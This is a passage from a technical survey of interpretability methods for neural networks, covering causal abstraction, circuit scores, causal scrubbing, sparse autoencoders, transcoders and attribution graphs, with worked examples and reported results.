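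| Prompts | Median $r^2$, log-odds | Median $r^2$, effects of deletion |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The gap almost disappears once the answer is fixed, and it reverses where both models were right. The last two rows should be read with caution, because selecting prompts that both models answered correctly narrows the range of the log-odds, which lowers their correlation. Agreement on the effects of deletion stays moderate in every row. The study is therefore evidence that open models predict only moderately well what drives closed ones. It is weaker evidence that models generally agree more on answers than on reasons.

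Inspecting the open models' internals was a poor substitute for removing a sentence from the prompt and measuring the effect. Attention weights, which determine how much a model draws on each word when it processes another, were very similar across the open models (median $r^2$ of 0.904). But an open model's attention to a sentence explained almost none of the variation in the effect of removing that sentence from another model's prompt (median $r^2$ of 0.002). Two models can therefore attend to the same sentences and still respond differently when those sentences are removed.

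A high $r^2$ would not show that an open model predicts effects within a tolerance. If every deletion changed the closed model's output three times as much as the open model's, $r^2$ would be 1, but each predicted effect would be a third of the actual effect. An auditor would have to estimate this ratio by testing some deletions on the closed model before using the open model to predict the effects of others.

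The medians also hide large differences between prompts. In a case study, Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to identify the passage sentence whose deletion changed GPT-4o's output the most. In the third of prompts where one sentence most strongly supported the answer, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for simple word overlap and 29% for random choice. On the remaining prompts, Qwen's success rate was 47%. Qwen's confidence in its answers did not help identify the prompts on which it was reliable.

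An outsider can run this check only if the closed model's provider releases probabilities. Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because their providers did not release them. For those models, an outsider could still delete sentences and count how often the answer changes, but would miss effects too small to change it.

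## Agreement with the model's internal mechanism

Tests that change only the input can't check the steps between input and output. To test a claim about those steps, a researcher has to change something inside the model f while it runs, and the surrogate g must be precise enough to predict the effect of each change. Researchers usually achieve this precision by writing g as a causal model, a short list of variables with a rule for computing each one from those before it.

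### When a causal model abstracts a network

Suppose a network $f$ adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. A surrogate might compute $P = x + y$ and then output $P + z$. It describes $f$'s mechanism correctly only if some part of $f$'s internal state represents $x + y$ and $f$ uses it to compute the output.

Causal abstraction makes that requirement exact. It uses a map $\tau$, which translates an internal state of the network into values for the surrogate's variables, and a map $\omega$, which translates an intervention on the network into one on the surrogate. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, give the condition, which for models that share the same inputs is

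$$\tau\big(f_i(b)\big) = g_{\omega(i)}(b)$$

for every input $b$ and every intervention $i$ in a stated set. Here $f_i(b)$ is the complete state of the network when it runs on $b$ under the intervention. Intervening on the network and then translating must give the same values as translating the intervention and then running the surrogate.

The interventions are usually interchange interventions. A researcher runs f on a source input, copies part of its internal state into a run on a base input, and lets that run finish. The copied value is one that f produces by itself. The surrogate predicts the resulting output.

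Let the base be 1, 2, 3, which the network adds to 6, and let the source be 4, 5, 7. If the copied state held the sum of the first two numbers, it brings 9 into the base run, where the network adds 3 and outputs 12. If it held the sum of the last two, it brings 12, the network adds 1 and the output is 13. The table includes the other possibilities:

| Copied state holds | Value on 4, 5, 7 | Still to add from 1, 2, 3 | Output |
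|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 4 | 2 + 3 | 9 |
| $y$ | 5 | 1 + 3 | 9 |
| $z$ | 7 | 1 + 2 | 10 |
| $x+y$ | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| $y+z$ | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| $x+z$ | 11 | 2 | 13 |
| $x+y+z$ | 16 | nothing | 16 |

An output of 12 fits only one row, but 13 fits two. A source of 4, 8, 7 would separate them, since the output would be 16 if the state held $y+z$ and 13 if it held $x+z$. Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs and report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs on which f and g agree after the swap:

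$$\text{IIA}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(b,s)\in\mathcal{D}}\mathbf{1}\big[f_{s\to b}=g_{s\to b}\big]$$

where $f_{s\to b}$ is the output of f on base $b$ after the copy from source $s$, and $g_{s\to b}$ is the surrogate's prediction.

A trained network rarely stores $P$ in one neuron. Distributed alignment search looks for it in a combination of neurons instead. If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the base and source activations and the $k$ columns of $R$ are perpendicular unit vectors, the method replaces $h_b$ with

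$$h_b + RR^{\top}(h_s-h_b)$$

which swaps the activation along $k$ directions and leaves the rest alone. Gradient descent picks the directions that make f agree with g as often as possible, so the search fits the map to the hypothesis under test.

Pîslar and colleagues applied this search to GPT-2 small, an early language model that they had trained further until it added three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. In layers 1 to 4, the search found each of the three numbers separately. By layer 11, only the complete sum fitted. In between, no partial sum fitted all the pairs, but $x+y$ fitted better than the others, probably because GPT-2 processes its input from left to right and can't use $z$ while it processes $y$.

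The surrogate in which $P$ is the complete sum scored perfectly at every layer. It specifies almost nothing about intermediate steps, so there is almost nothing for the test to refute. Pîslar and colleagues therefore let different inputs use different surrogates, and report how many inputs are assigned a surrogate with real intermediate steps at each level of accuracy.

### Circuit scores

To score a circuit, researchers ablate the rest of the network and see how much of the behaviour survives. They can replace the excluded signals with zeros (zero ablation), with averages over many prompts (mean ablation), or with the values from another prompt, called the donor (resampling). Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, score a circuit $S$ under ablation type $a$ by

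$$F_a(S)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_f(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{S,a}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $p_f$ and $p_{S,a}$ are the output probabilities of the intact network and of the circuit. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate, so the best possible score is zero. The circuit literature calls this score "faithfulness", but it compares outputs, and only indirectly tests how f produces them.

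A high score shows that a circuit is sufficient, meaning it can produce the behaviour without the rest of the network. A circuit is necessary if removing it from the intact network destroys the behaviour. It is complete if it contains every part that f uses for the behaviour, and minimal if removing any of its parts would make it insufficient.

An example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that these demands can conflict. A network receives $X$, which is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, $A$ and $B$, each copy $X$, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Ablation sets a node to 0.

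| Circuit | Sufficient | Necessary | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | yes | no | no | yes |
| $B$ | yes | no | no | yes |
| $A$ and $B$ | yes | yes | yes | no |

All the circuits in the table have perfect scores, and requiring minimality rules out the only complete one. Changing one node at a time shows which circuit is complete. If $X=1$ and a researcher sets $A$ to 0, the network still outputs 1 because $B$ is intact, but the circuit containing only $A$ predicts 0. The circuit containing only $B$ fails in the same way when the researcher sets $B$ to 0. Only the circuit with both nodes correctly predicts the network's output after every such change.

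### Causal scrubbing and the weight-sparse transformers

In 2022, Chan and colleagues proposed causal scrubbing, a stricter test than ablating the rest of the network because it also tests a researcher's claims about the parts inside the circuit. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) summarise it as two conditions in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. If two values of a node mean the same thing under the hypothesis, swapping them must not affect performance. If a node is irrelevant under the hypothesis, replacing its value with any value it takes on ordinary text must not affect performance either.

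Suppose a researcher claims that a neuron records only whether a string of text opened with a single or a double quotation mark. To test this claim by causal scrubbing, the researcher takes a prompt with a double mark and replaces the neuron's value with its value on another random prompt with a double mark. Every supposedly irrelevant node gets its value from random text. If the neuron also records the string's length, and later layers use that information, the network will start to make mistakes.

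Mean ablation can miss errors that scrubbing exposes. For example, a circuit might always give the right answer a lead of 1 over the wrong one, while two nodes outside the circuit add $u$ and $-u$ to that lead, where $u$ is equally likely to be 2 or −2. In the intact network, the two values cancel. Mean ablation replaces both with their mean, 0, so the circuit still answers every prompt correctly. Scrubbing instead draws each node's value from a separate random prompt, so the two add −4 a quarter of the time, which changes the lead to −3 and makes the answer wrong. The claim that each node is irrelevant is false because the network relies on their values cancelling.

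Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, so that each neuron connects to few others. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right mark to close a string, they used mean ablation to find the smallest circuit that still performed well. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary network with similar overall performance. The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Ablating the circuits while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

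Gao and colleagues' circuits did not fully pass causal scrubbing. To check that values with the same meaning are interchangeable, the researchers forced every node to take only two values. This worked for some tasks but not for others. The two-value limit may be part of the problem, since one node had three meaningful levels, for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. In early experiments, causal scrubbing's condition on irrelevant nodes was much harder to meet than mean ablation, which they used instead. They argue that mean ablation is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, because pushing a network into unusual states should hurt performance far more often than it helps. Nodes whose effects cancel out are an exception, though nobody knows how common they are.

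Taking replacement values from closely matched prompts can hide gaps in a circuit. In one task, the network must remember whether a variable is a set or a string, and both prompts in each pair use the same variable name. Copying values between them leaves the name unchanged, so the test misses the part of the network that carries the name to the end of the prompt. A circuit can therefore score well and still be seriously incomplete.

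The best evidence for one of the circuits came from a prediction about the intact network. The circuit decides how many brackets should close a list by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. If the intact network does the same, a long list should dilute the signal and make the network close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The intact network made this mistake, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability. An explanation that only fitted the original prompts would have given no reason to expect it. But weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, so researchers can't yet study the most capable systems this way.

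### When the circuit score prefers the worse circuit

Researchers also use circuit scores to choose between candidate circuits. Geng and colleagues tested how well this works, using four tasks for which earlier researchers had published circuits in pretrained language models, and ten small models with planted mechanisms. One of the four tasks is indirect object identification, in which the model has to complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary".

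Geng and colleagues ran four automated discovery methods (EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP) 30 times each on every task. They cut each circuit to the size of the published or planted one, so that no circuit had an advantage from being larger. They computed the circuit score on 100 prompts. On another 100, they resampled with three donors per prompt and measured $Q$, the share of answers on which the circuit agreed with f. For one task, which asks for a year later than a given one, $Q$ counted valid answers instead. They call a pair of circuits misranked if the score ranks the one with the lower $Q$ higher.

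For the four pretrained tasks, the table gives the share of pairs that the score misranked, with the average loss in $Q$, in percentage points, in brackets:

| Discovery method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.82) | 23.1% (2.59) | 44.1% (4.07) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.10) | 46.2% (1.54) | 37.6% (1.44) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.87) | 25.2% (1.26) | 39.9% (1.40) |
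| Edge-SP | 13.2% (1.96) | 18.8% (4.25) | 42.9% (11.75) |

Under resampling, the score misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs, but the average losses were only 0.9 to 2.0 points. With 100 prompts and three donors, one point is about three answers out of 300. Many of these circuits were nearly tied, so a new set of prompts might well have reversed their order.

The score also made larger errors in a separate experiment without any discovery method, in which Geng and colleagues swapped parts of the published circuits for other parts of the network. Under resampling, the score misranked 2,879 pairs of these edited circuits on the pretrained tasks, and the loss was at least 5 points for 333 of those pairs. On the task about years, the error rate rose from 4.4% under resampling to 53.4% under zero ablation, which is about the same as choosing at random. The average loss under zero ablation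 was 25.5 points.

The choice of ablation therefore matters a great deal, but the table doesn't prove that resampling is the right one, because $Q$ also uses resampling, which gives the resampling score an advantage. Changing the score's formula made little difference. On the pretrained tasks under resampling, the KL score misranked 18.0% of pairs overall, and two scores based on the gap between right and wrong answers misranked 16.4% and 17.6%.

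Geng and colleagues describe a problem they call context distortion. The parts of a circuit receive inputs from the rest of the network, so ablating the rest makes them compute under abnormal conditions. A circuit may score well because it still works under those conditions, even if it is a poor account of the intact network.

The test of this explanation used 100 misranked pairs in which the loss was at least half a point and the error appeared on both sets of prompts. Restoring the intact network's signals on some of the ablated connections, while leaving the circuits unchanged, reversed the wrong preference in 96 of the 100 pairs. In 60 of them, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

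The search could try up to 50 random selections of connections for each pair, so it had many chances to succeed, although a reversal counted only if it also held on new prompts. How surprising 96 is depends on how often the same search overturns correct rankings. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the restored signals may supply information that the circuit could not compute by itself. The experiment supports their explanation for these cases but does not provide a better score.

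$Q$ and the KL score both measure output agreement, so neither can show which circuit contains the steps that f takes. Suppose f gives "Mary" a probability of 0.55 and "John" 0.45. One circuit gives them 0.90 and 0.10, and a second gives 0.49 and 0.51. The first scores better on $Q$ because its top answer is the same as f's. The second has a much better KL score, with a divergence of 0.007 against 0.41.

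Tests on models with planted mechanisms confirm this. In one model, the planted circuit agreed with f on 97.78% of answers, while 30 different circuits of the same size, all found by EAP-IG, averaged 100%, so the true mechanism scored lowest of the 31. Geng and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that the score fails relative to behaviour.

### Several explanations can pass the same tests

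When researchers can check every candidate explanation, they still find that more than one is valid. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes a study that listed all the valid explanations of small networks trained on logical functions. A single network had several error-free circuits, a single circuit had several valid interpretations, and several algorithms passed causal abstraction tests.

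In large networks, several circuits are likely to match the model's behaviour equally well. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, circuits with little overlap can all reproduce the same behaviour. The argument is that a circuit's output depends on the sum of its parts' contributions, and there are far more combinations of parts than distinguishable sums. For example, there are 184,756 ways to choose 10 connections out of 20. If their sums all lie between −50 and 50, and differences below 0.01 don't affect the answer, about 18 combinations share each distinguishable value on average. A real network has many thousands of connections, and so far more possible combinations.

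The size of the problem seems to vary by prompt. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternative circuits were common when a language model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

Having several circuits is harmless if they are all versions of one computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues varied the input statistics but kept the task the same, and found circuits that had different parts but did the same thing. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis, such as how to ablate, and traced their effect through to a statement for a regulator. The resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so two competent auditors could make different choices and report different mechanisms for the same f.

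Stricter criteria can rule out some candidate explanations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recommend testing whether a circuit is specific to the behaviour, in addition to testing sufficiency and necessity and using interchange interventions. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measured specificity across tasks and consistency across inputs. Circuits made of large components, such as whole attention heads and MLP blocks, were consistent across inputs but largely the same for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to their task but changed with the input, so neither level of detail gave a stable account of how the model does a particular task.

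When several explanations remain, researchers can decide between them only with an intervention for which they predict different results, such as one using the source input 4, 8, 7. If no such intervention exists, the choice is a matter of convenience. The choice is harder when one exists but nobody has tried it.

### Testing whether two models share an interpretation

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, accept that interpretations are not unique. They address the easier problem of testing whether two networks share an interpretation, without working out what it is. Researchers could then save a great deal of effort by studying a small network and applying the findings to a large one.

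They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all such networks, so they make a sample. They take a network $f_1$ and alter parts outside its circuit, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. They then compare internal representations, using a distance based on how well a linear transformation can turn one network's activations into another's. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ work in the same way, $f_1$ should be no closer to its own altered copy than to $f_2$. They repeat the comparison $n$ times in both directions, count the number of times $s$ that a network is at least as close to its own copy as to the other network, and compute

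$$\text{congruity}=1-\left|\frac{s}{n}-1\right|$$

With two comparisons per round, $s/n$ is about 1 if the networks are indistinguishable, which gives a congruity of 1. If the altered copy is always closer, $s/n$ is 2 and congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tested congruity on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Networks that shared an algorithm had high congruity. Networks with different algorithms had lower congruity, averaging 0.43 between two sorting algorithms and 0.01 between a sorting algorithm and a counting one. So the measure also reflects how similar two algorithms are.

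Earlier studies of indirect object identification had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia family. Average congruity was 0.13 between the families and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This agrees with the earlier studies but isn't fully independent of them, because Sun and Toneva used the published circuits to decide which parts they could safely alter. If a circuit is incomplete, some of the altered copies may work differently from the original. High congruity also doesn't validate any particular description of the shared mechanism, so a researcher still has to test the description on at least one of the networks.

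### The objection that flexible mappings make abstraction trivial

Causal abstraction requires a map from the network's states to the surrogate's variables, and the definition does not limit the map's complexity. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that, without such a limit, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs that task. The proof assumes that the inputs are countable, that no two inputs produce the same state in any layer, that each layer has states leading to every possible output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

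The proof relies on the freedom to relabel states. Because every input produces a different state, the map can give each state two labels, one for the value of $P$ that the surrogate would compute and one for everything else. An interchange intervention combines the $P$ label from the source with the other label from the base. The map can send this new combination to any state that makes the network give the predicted output. The test then succeeds because of how the map was chosen, so the result does not show whether the network ever computes $P$.

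The experiments show that researchers can find such maps in practice. Flexible non-linear maps reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on indirect object identification, using language models with random weights that can't do the task at all. Accuracy exceeded 80% for small random networks on a different task. These scores are from held-out examples, so an ordinary held-out test does not detect the problem.

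The simplest response is to allow only linear maps, as distributed alignment search does. With this restriction, accuracy on indirect object identification was close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and it rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. The test can therefore distinguish a trained network from a random one. But it assumes that networks store information linearly, and researchers have found exceptions. A linear test may reject a correct surrogate because f stores the relevant variable nonlinearly.

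Another reply is to test whether the map generalises. The theorem establishes that a suitable map exists, but finding it may require complete knowledge of the network, and a map learned from limited data may not work on new inputs. Tests on quite different inputs are therefore valuable, especially since the results for random networks show that generalisation to similar inputs is not enough. Researchers can also report how accuracy depends on the map's complexity. Simpler maps became sufficient as training progressed, so the complexity needed does reflect something about the network, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much.

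Linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Let $n$ be an activation that makes the next verb plural when positive and singular when negative, and let $q$, the gender neuron's activation, be −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman". Both subjects are singular, so their states $(n,q)$ are $(-1,-3)$ and $(-1,3)$. Suppose we replace the component of the "man" state along the direction $(1,1)$ with that of the "woman" state. The states differ by $(0,6)$, whose component along $(1,1)$ is $(3,3)$, so the new state is $(2,0)$ and the verb becomes plural. The intervention makes it look as if the network used gender to choose between "is" and "are", although the gender neuron has no effect on the verb.

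False links also appear in real models. Using linear maps only slightly more flexible than the usual rotations, researchers found one between gender and verb number in Pythia-1b. They also re-examined the plausible claim that Llama 3.1 8B carries the one when it adds two-digit numbers. Copying the supposed carry signal between sums did change the answer by 10, but removing the two directions involved lowered addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This small drop is not conclusive, because a model can sometimes compensate for missing parts. However, the researchers also used the same signal to shift answers by amounts other than 10, which a real carry would not explain.

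An earlier dispute concerned a narrower version of this problem. Makelov and colleagues had shown that an intervention can combine a direction the network ignores with a dormant one that affects the output, and called the results illusions. Wu and colleagues replied that a real variable may lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so using such directions doesn't prove an account false. Sutter and colleagues base their case instead on the two directions having no causal connection in normal operation. They concede that this independence is hard to define in a deep network, so as a practical check they plot how the output changes as they move the internal state along the directions the search has found. For genuine subject-verb agreement, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For the supposed carry signal, the direction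 that separated the sums was perpendicular to the one that changed the answer.

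## Reconstruction as a test of features and text descriptions

An interchange intervention tests an existing hypothesis, such as "this state holds $x+y$". For most of what a large language model does, nobody has a hypothesis that precise. Researchers therefore look for units of explanation by training a second network to reconstruct the activations of f. A good reconstruction means that the units carry most of the information in an activation. Reconstruction quality is output fidelity applied to an internal state, and it does not show what f does with that state.

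### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder turns an activation $h$ into a long list of feature activations $a$, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds $h$ from the list:

$$a=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}\,a+b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In a typical version, training reduces

$$\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\sum_i a_i$$

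The second term penalises activity, so the network has to represent each activation with a few features. Without this penalty, it could copy $h$. The loss does not reward readability. As Šekrst and Geld point out, people or other models label the features afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate each feature most. A label can fit those inputs and still name something that merely occurs alongside what the feature responds to.

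A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output. It imitates a step of the computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder re-expresses a single state, so only the transcoder lets a researcher follow one feature's contribution through the MLP to a later feature. Transcoders don't seem to be less accurate. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trained both kinds on an image generator, and the transcoders' error was similar or slightly lower in all six comparisons for the same number of active features.

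Researchers often report the quality of a reconstruction as explained variance, which is $R^2$ for vectors:

$$\text{EV}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Ameisen and colleagues reported normalised errors of about 11.5% for an 18-layer research model, with 88 features active per word piece, and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 235 active. If they normalised by variance, as is usual, the explained variance was about 0.88 and 0.78. A high value can hide an important gap. Suppose f decides whether to refuse a request using a direction that accounts for 1% of the variance. A reconstruction that drops this direction entirely can still score 0.99.

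### Building an attribution graph

When the transcoder replaces every MLP at once, each layer receives the errors of the layers before it. The largest copy of the 18-layer model predicted the same next word piece as the original on only 50% of test prompts. The test was hard because Ameisen and colleagues kept only prompts on which the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

For a single prompt, the frozen attention patterns and the correction terms, which are each layer's reconstruction error, make the copy match f exactly. This happens however poor the transcoder is, so the match is no evidence for the explanation. Freezing attention, along with the normalisation factors, makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. The attribution graph records these effects. Its nodes are the active features, the words of the prompt, the reconstruction errors and the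 candidate outputs, and the edge from node $s$ to node $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection on this prompt. A graph for a short prompt can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune it to about a tenth of its nodes and then group similar features by hand into "supernodes" such as "Texas".

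The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt through features, rather than from error nodes. It is computed by rescaling the absolute sizes of the edges into each node to sum to 1, multiplying them along every path from the prompt to the output, and adding up the results. Suppose the output gets 0.7 of its input from a feature and 0.3 from an error node, and the feature gets 0.8 from the prompt and 0.2 from an earlier error node. The replacement score is then $0.7\times0.8=0.56$. The completeness score, a more lenient measure, averages the error-free share of each node's input, weighted by the node's influence on the output. In this example it is $(1\times0.7+0.7\times0.8)/1.7\approx0.74$.

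On one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder had a replacement score of 0.61, against 0.37 for separate transcoders at each layer. Their completeness scores were almost the same (0.80 and 0.78). The replacement scores can differ this much because longer paths lose influence to errors at more steps. If errors supply 20% of the input at every step, a two-step path keeps 64% of the influence and a four-step path keeps 41%.

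A cross-layer transcoder shortens paths by merging repeated steps, but the model f may actually take those steps. When Ameisen and colleagues traced the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", the layer-by-layer graph contained features for Copenhagen and Denmark that reinforced each other over several layers, which the cross-layer graph does not show. If f also works that way, the cross-layer graph is less faithful than the layer-by-layer graph, even though it scores better.

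Readable graphs score even lower. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) examines a graph from the small open model Gemma-2-2B for a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The paper's automatic method grouped 458 of the graph's 1,182 features into eight supernodes, with a replacement score of 0.53. A hand-annotated version used 21 features and scored 0.30. Someone who reads the hand-annotated version therefore sees less than a third of the influence, and all these scores describe the copy rather than f.

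### What error terms and frozen attention hide

An error node has no incoming edges, so a path traced back to one stops there. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled letters, for malware. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. In the graphs that Mazur and colleagues built for image features, error nodes carried 30% of the input to the feature under study and other features carried 46%.

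A graph built with frozen attention patterns doesn't explain why the model attended to particular tokens. For example, Haiku answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, where B was 1945. The graph traces the answer to a feature that responds to the letter B in the list of options. This explanation is accurate but almost useless, because the interesting step, how the model picked out B as the right option, happened in the attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which this gap made their graphs "essentially useless".

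### Changing a feature in the original network

The most important check tests f itself rather than the copy. A researcher uses the graph to predict what changing a feature will do, then makes the change in f and observes the result.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku and the question about Dallas. Their graph ran from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and inserted features for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento". If Haiku had memorised that Dallas goes with Austin and the Texas features played no part, suppressing them should have had little effect. The features belong to the transcoder, but the answer came from the original model, so the graph could have failed this test. However, the inserted California features may have pushed the model towards Sacramento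 by a route it does not normally use.

The same kind of test gave a mixed result for the sum 36 + 59. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98. It kept the tens digit, as the graph implied, and the new last digit matched that of 9 + 9. By that logic, reversing the features for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91.

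On the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and compared the effect on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.72. The graphs are therefore fairly good at showing which effects are larger, but a rank correlation does not measure whether the predicted sizes of those effects are right.

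The other measurement compared the effects of making the same change in the local copy and in the original. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. These figures are consistent, since two changes of equal length with a cosine of 0.8 have a squared difference of $2-2\times0.8=0.4$ times their squared length. The match became much worse over further layers. So the copy predicts nearby effects moderately well but distant ones poorly, and most users care about the output, which is usually many layers away.

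Several choices also made the tests easier to pass. The researchers kept attention frozen in the original model during the interventions, which nearly guarantees that a feature's direct effects match the graph, so only the indirect effects test it. In the case studies, they changed groups of features together, often pushed them to negative multiples of their normal values, and reported the range of layers with the largest effect. They describe this validation as "very coarse" and write that a graph would ideally predict how changing any feature at any layer affects any other feature.

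### Matched random features as controls

Changing any set of features enough might alter a model's answer, so Birardi and Paulo compared labelled features with random ones. In each trial they suppressed the features for one entity, such as Indiana and its capital, amplified those for another, such as Minnesota and its capital, and checked whether Gemma's answer switched to the second capital. Each random set had as many features in each layer as the labelled set. They let attention change freely, which makes the test harder to pass than one with frozen attention.

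| Question | Pairs | Labelled features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

Highly influential features did little better than random ones. When Birardi and Paulo ignored the labels and changed the features with the most influence in the graph, matching the total influence of the labelled set, only 4.2% of the state capitals switched. The labelled features had some advantage over the random control, because each pair counted as a success if any of seven combinations of labels worked, while the control had three draws. Both tests searched for the best strength, however, and a few more draws for the control would not close the 72-point gap.

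In three of the four domains, the random sets suppressed the original answer more than the labelled sets did. An experiment that checked only whether the original answer disappeared would have favoured the wrong features, so the useful prediction is which specific new answer replaces it.

The swaps test the feature labels better than they test the proposed reasoning path. Some of the amplified features, such as "Say (Austin)", promote the answer itself, so boosting them can produce "Austin" without any step through Texas. Only a swap restricted to the state features directly tests whether the model reasons through the state.

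### The same method on an image generator

Mazur and colleagues extended circuit tracing to FLUX.1[schnell], which turns noise into a picture in four steps and processes the prompt and the image in separate streams. In their graphs, the prompt's share of the influence on image features fell from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the last. Suppressing the prompt features for "cat" in the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of pictures, while suppressing them in the last two steps removed it from none. Earlier research had found that models of this kind rely on the prompt early on, so the result confirms that the graphs recover a known pattern.

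A less expected prediction came from a feature that responds to the word "dog" and, in the graph, suppresses cat features. Suppressing the dog features removed the dog in 29 of 36 pictures but produced a cat in only one. Reversing the cat-suppressing feature alone produced no cats. Doing both turned the dog into a cat in 36.1% of pictures, but the comparison is not clean because the combined test also used weaker changes than the separate ones.

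The researchers' best control compares the graph with simpler ways of choosing features. FLUX tends to paint a stop sign red even when prompted for a white one. The researchers tested eight prompts of this kind, with 30 pictures each. They suppressed one red feature in the image stream together with three other features, and varied only how they chose those three. An annotator judged the pictures without knowing which method had produced them.

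| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| The red feature alone | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Plus three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Plus three that tend to be active with it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Plus three from its attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The difference of 5.4 points between the last two rows is not statistically significant. Choosing features that are active together, which requires no graph, was about as good at getting the colour right as using the graph, but it ruined the object more often. Using the graph ruined the object in about 33 of 240 pictures, and 30 of those came from one prompt, for a blue strawberry.

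The researchers inspected roughly 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs before choosing their case studies. They kept a graph if it suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the test succeeded. The successes show what the method can find, but not how often a randomly chosen graph would be right.

### Turning activations into text and back

A natural language autoencoder replaces the list of features with English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, at Anthropic, train it in a loop:

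1. They run f on a text and record the activation $h$ at one layer $l$, about two-thirds of the way through the network, scaled to length 1.
2. The verbalizer, a copy of f, receives a fixed prompt in which $h$ takes the place of one word, and writes a description $z$ of a few short paragraphs.
3. The reconstructor, a copy of the first $l$ layers of f, reads only $z$ and produces an activation $\hat h$.
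4. The error $\|h-\hat h\|^2$ trains both. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

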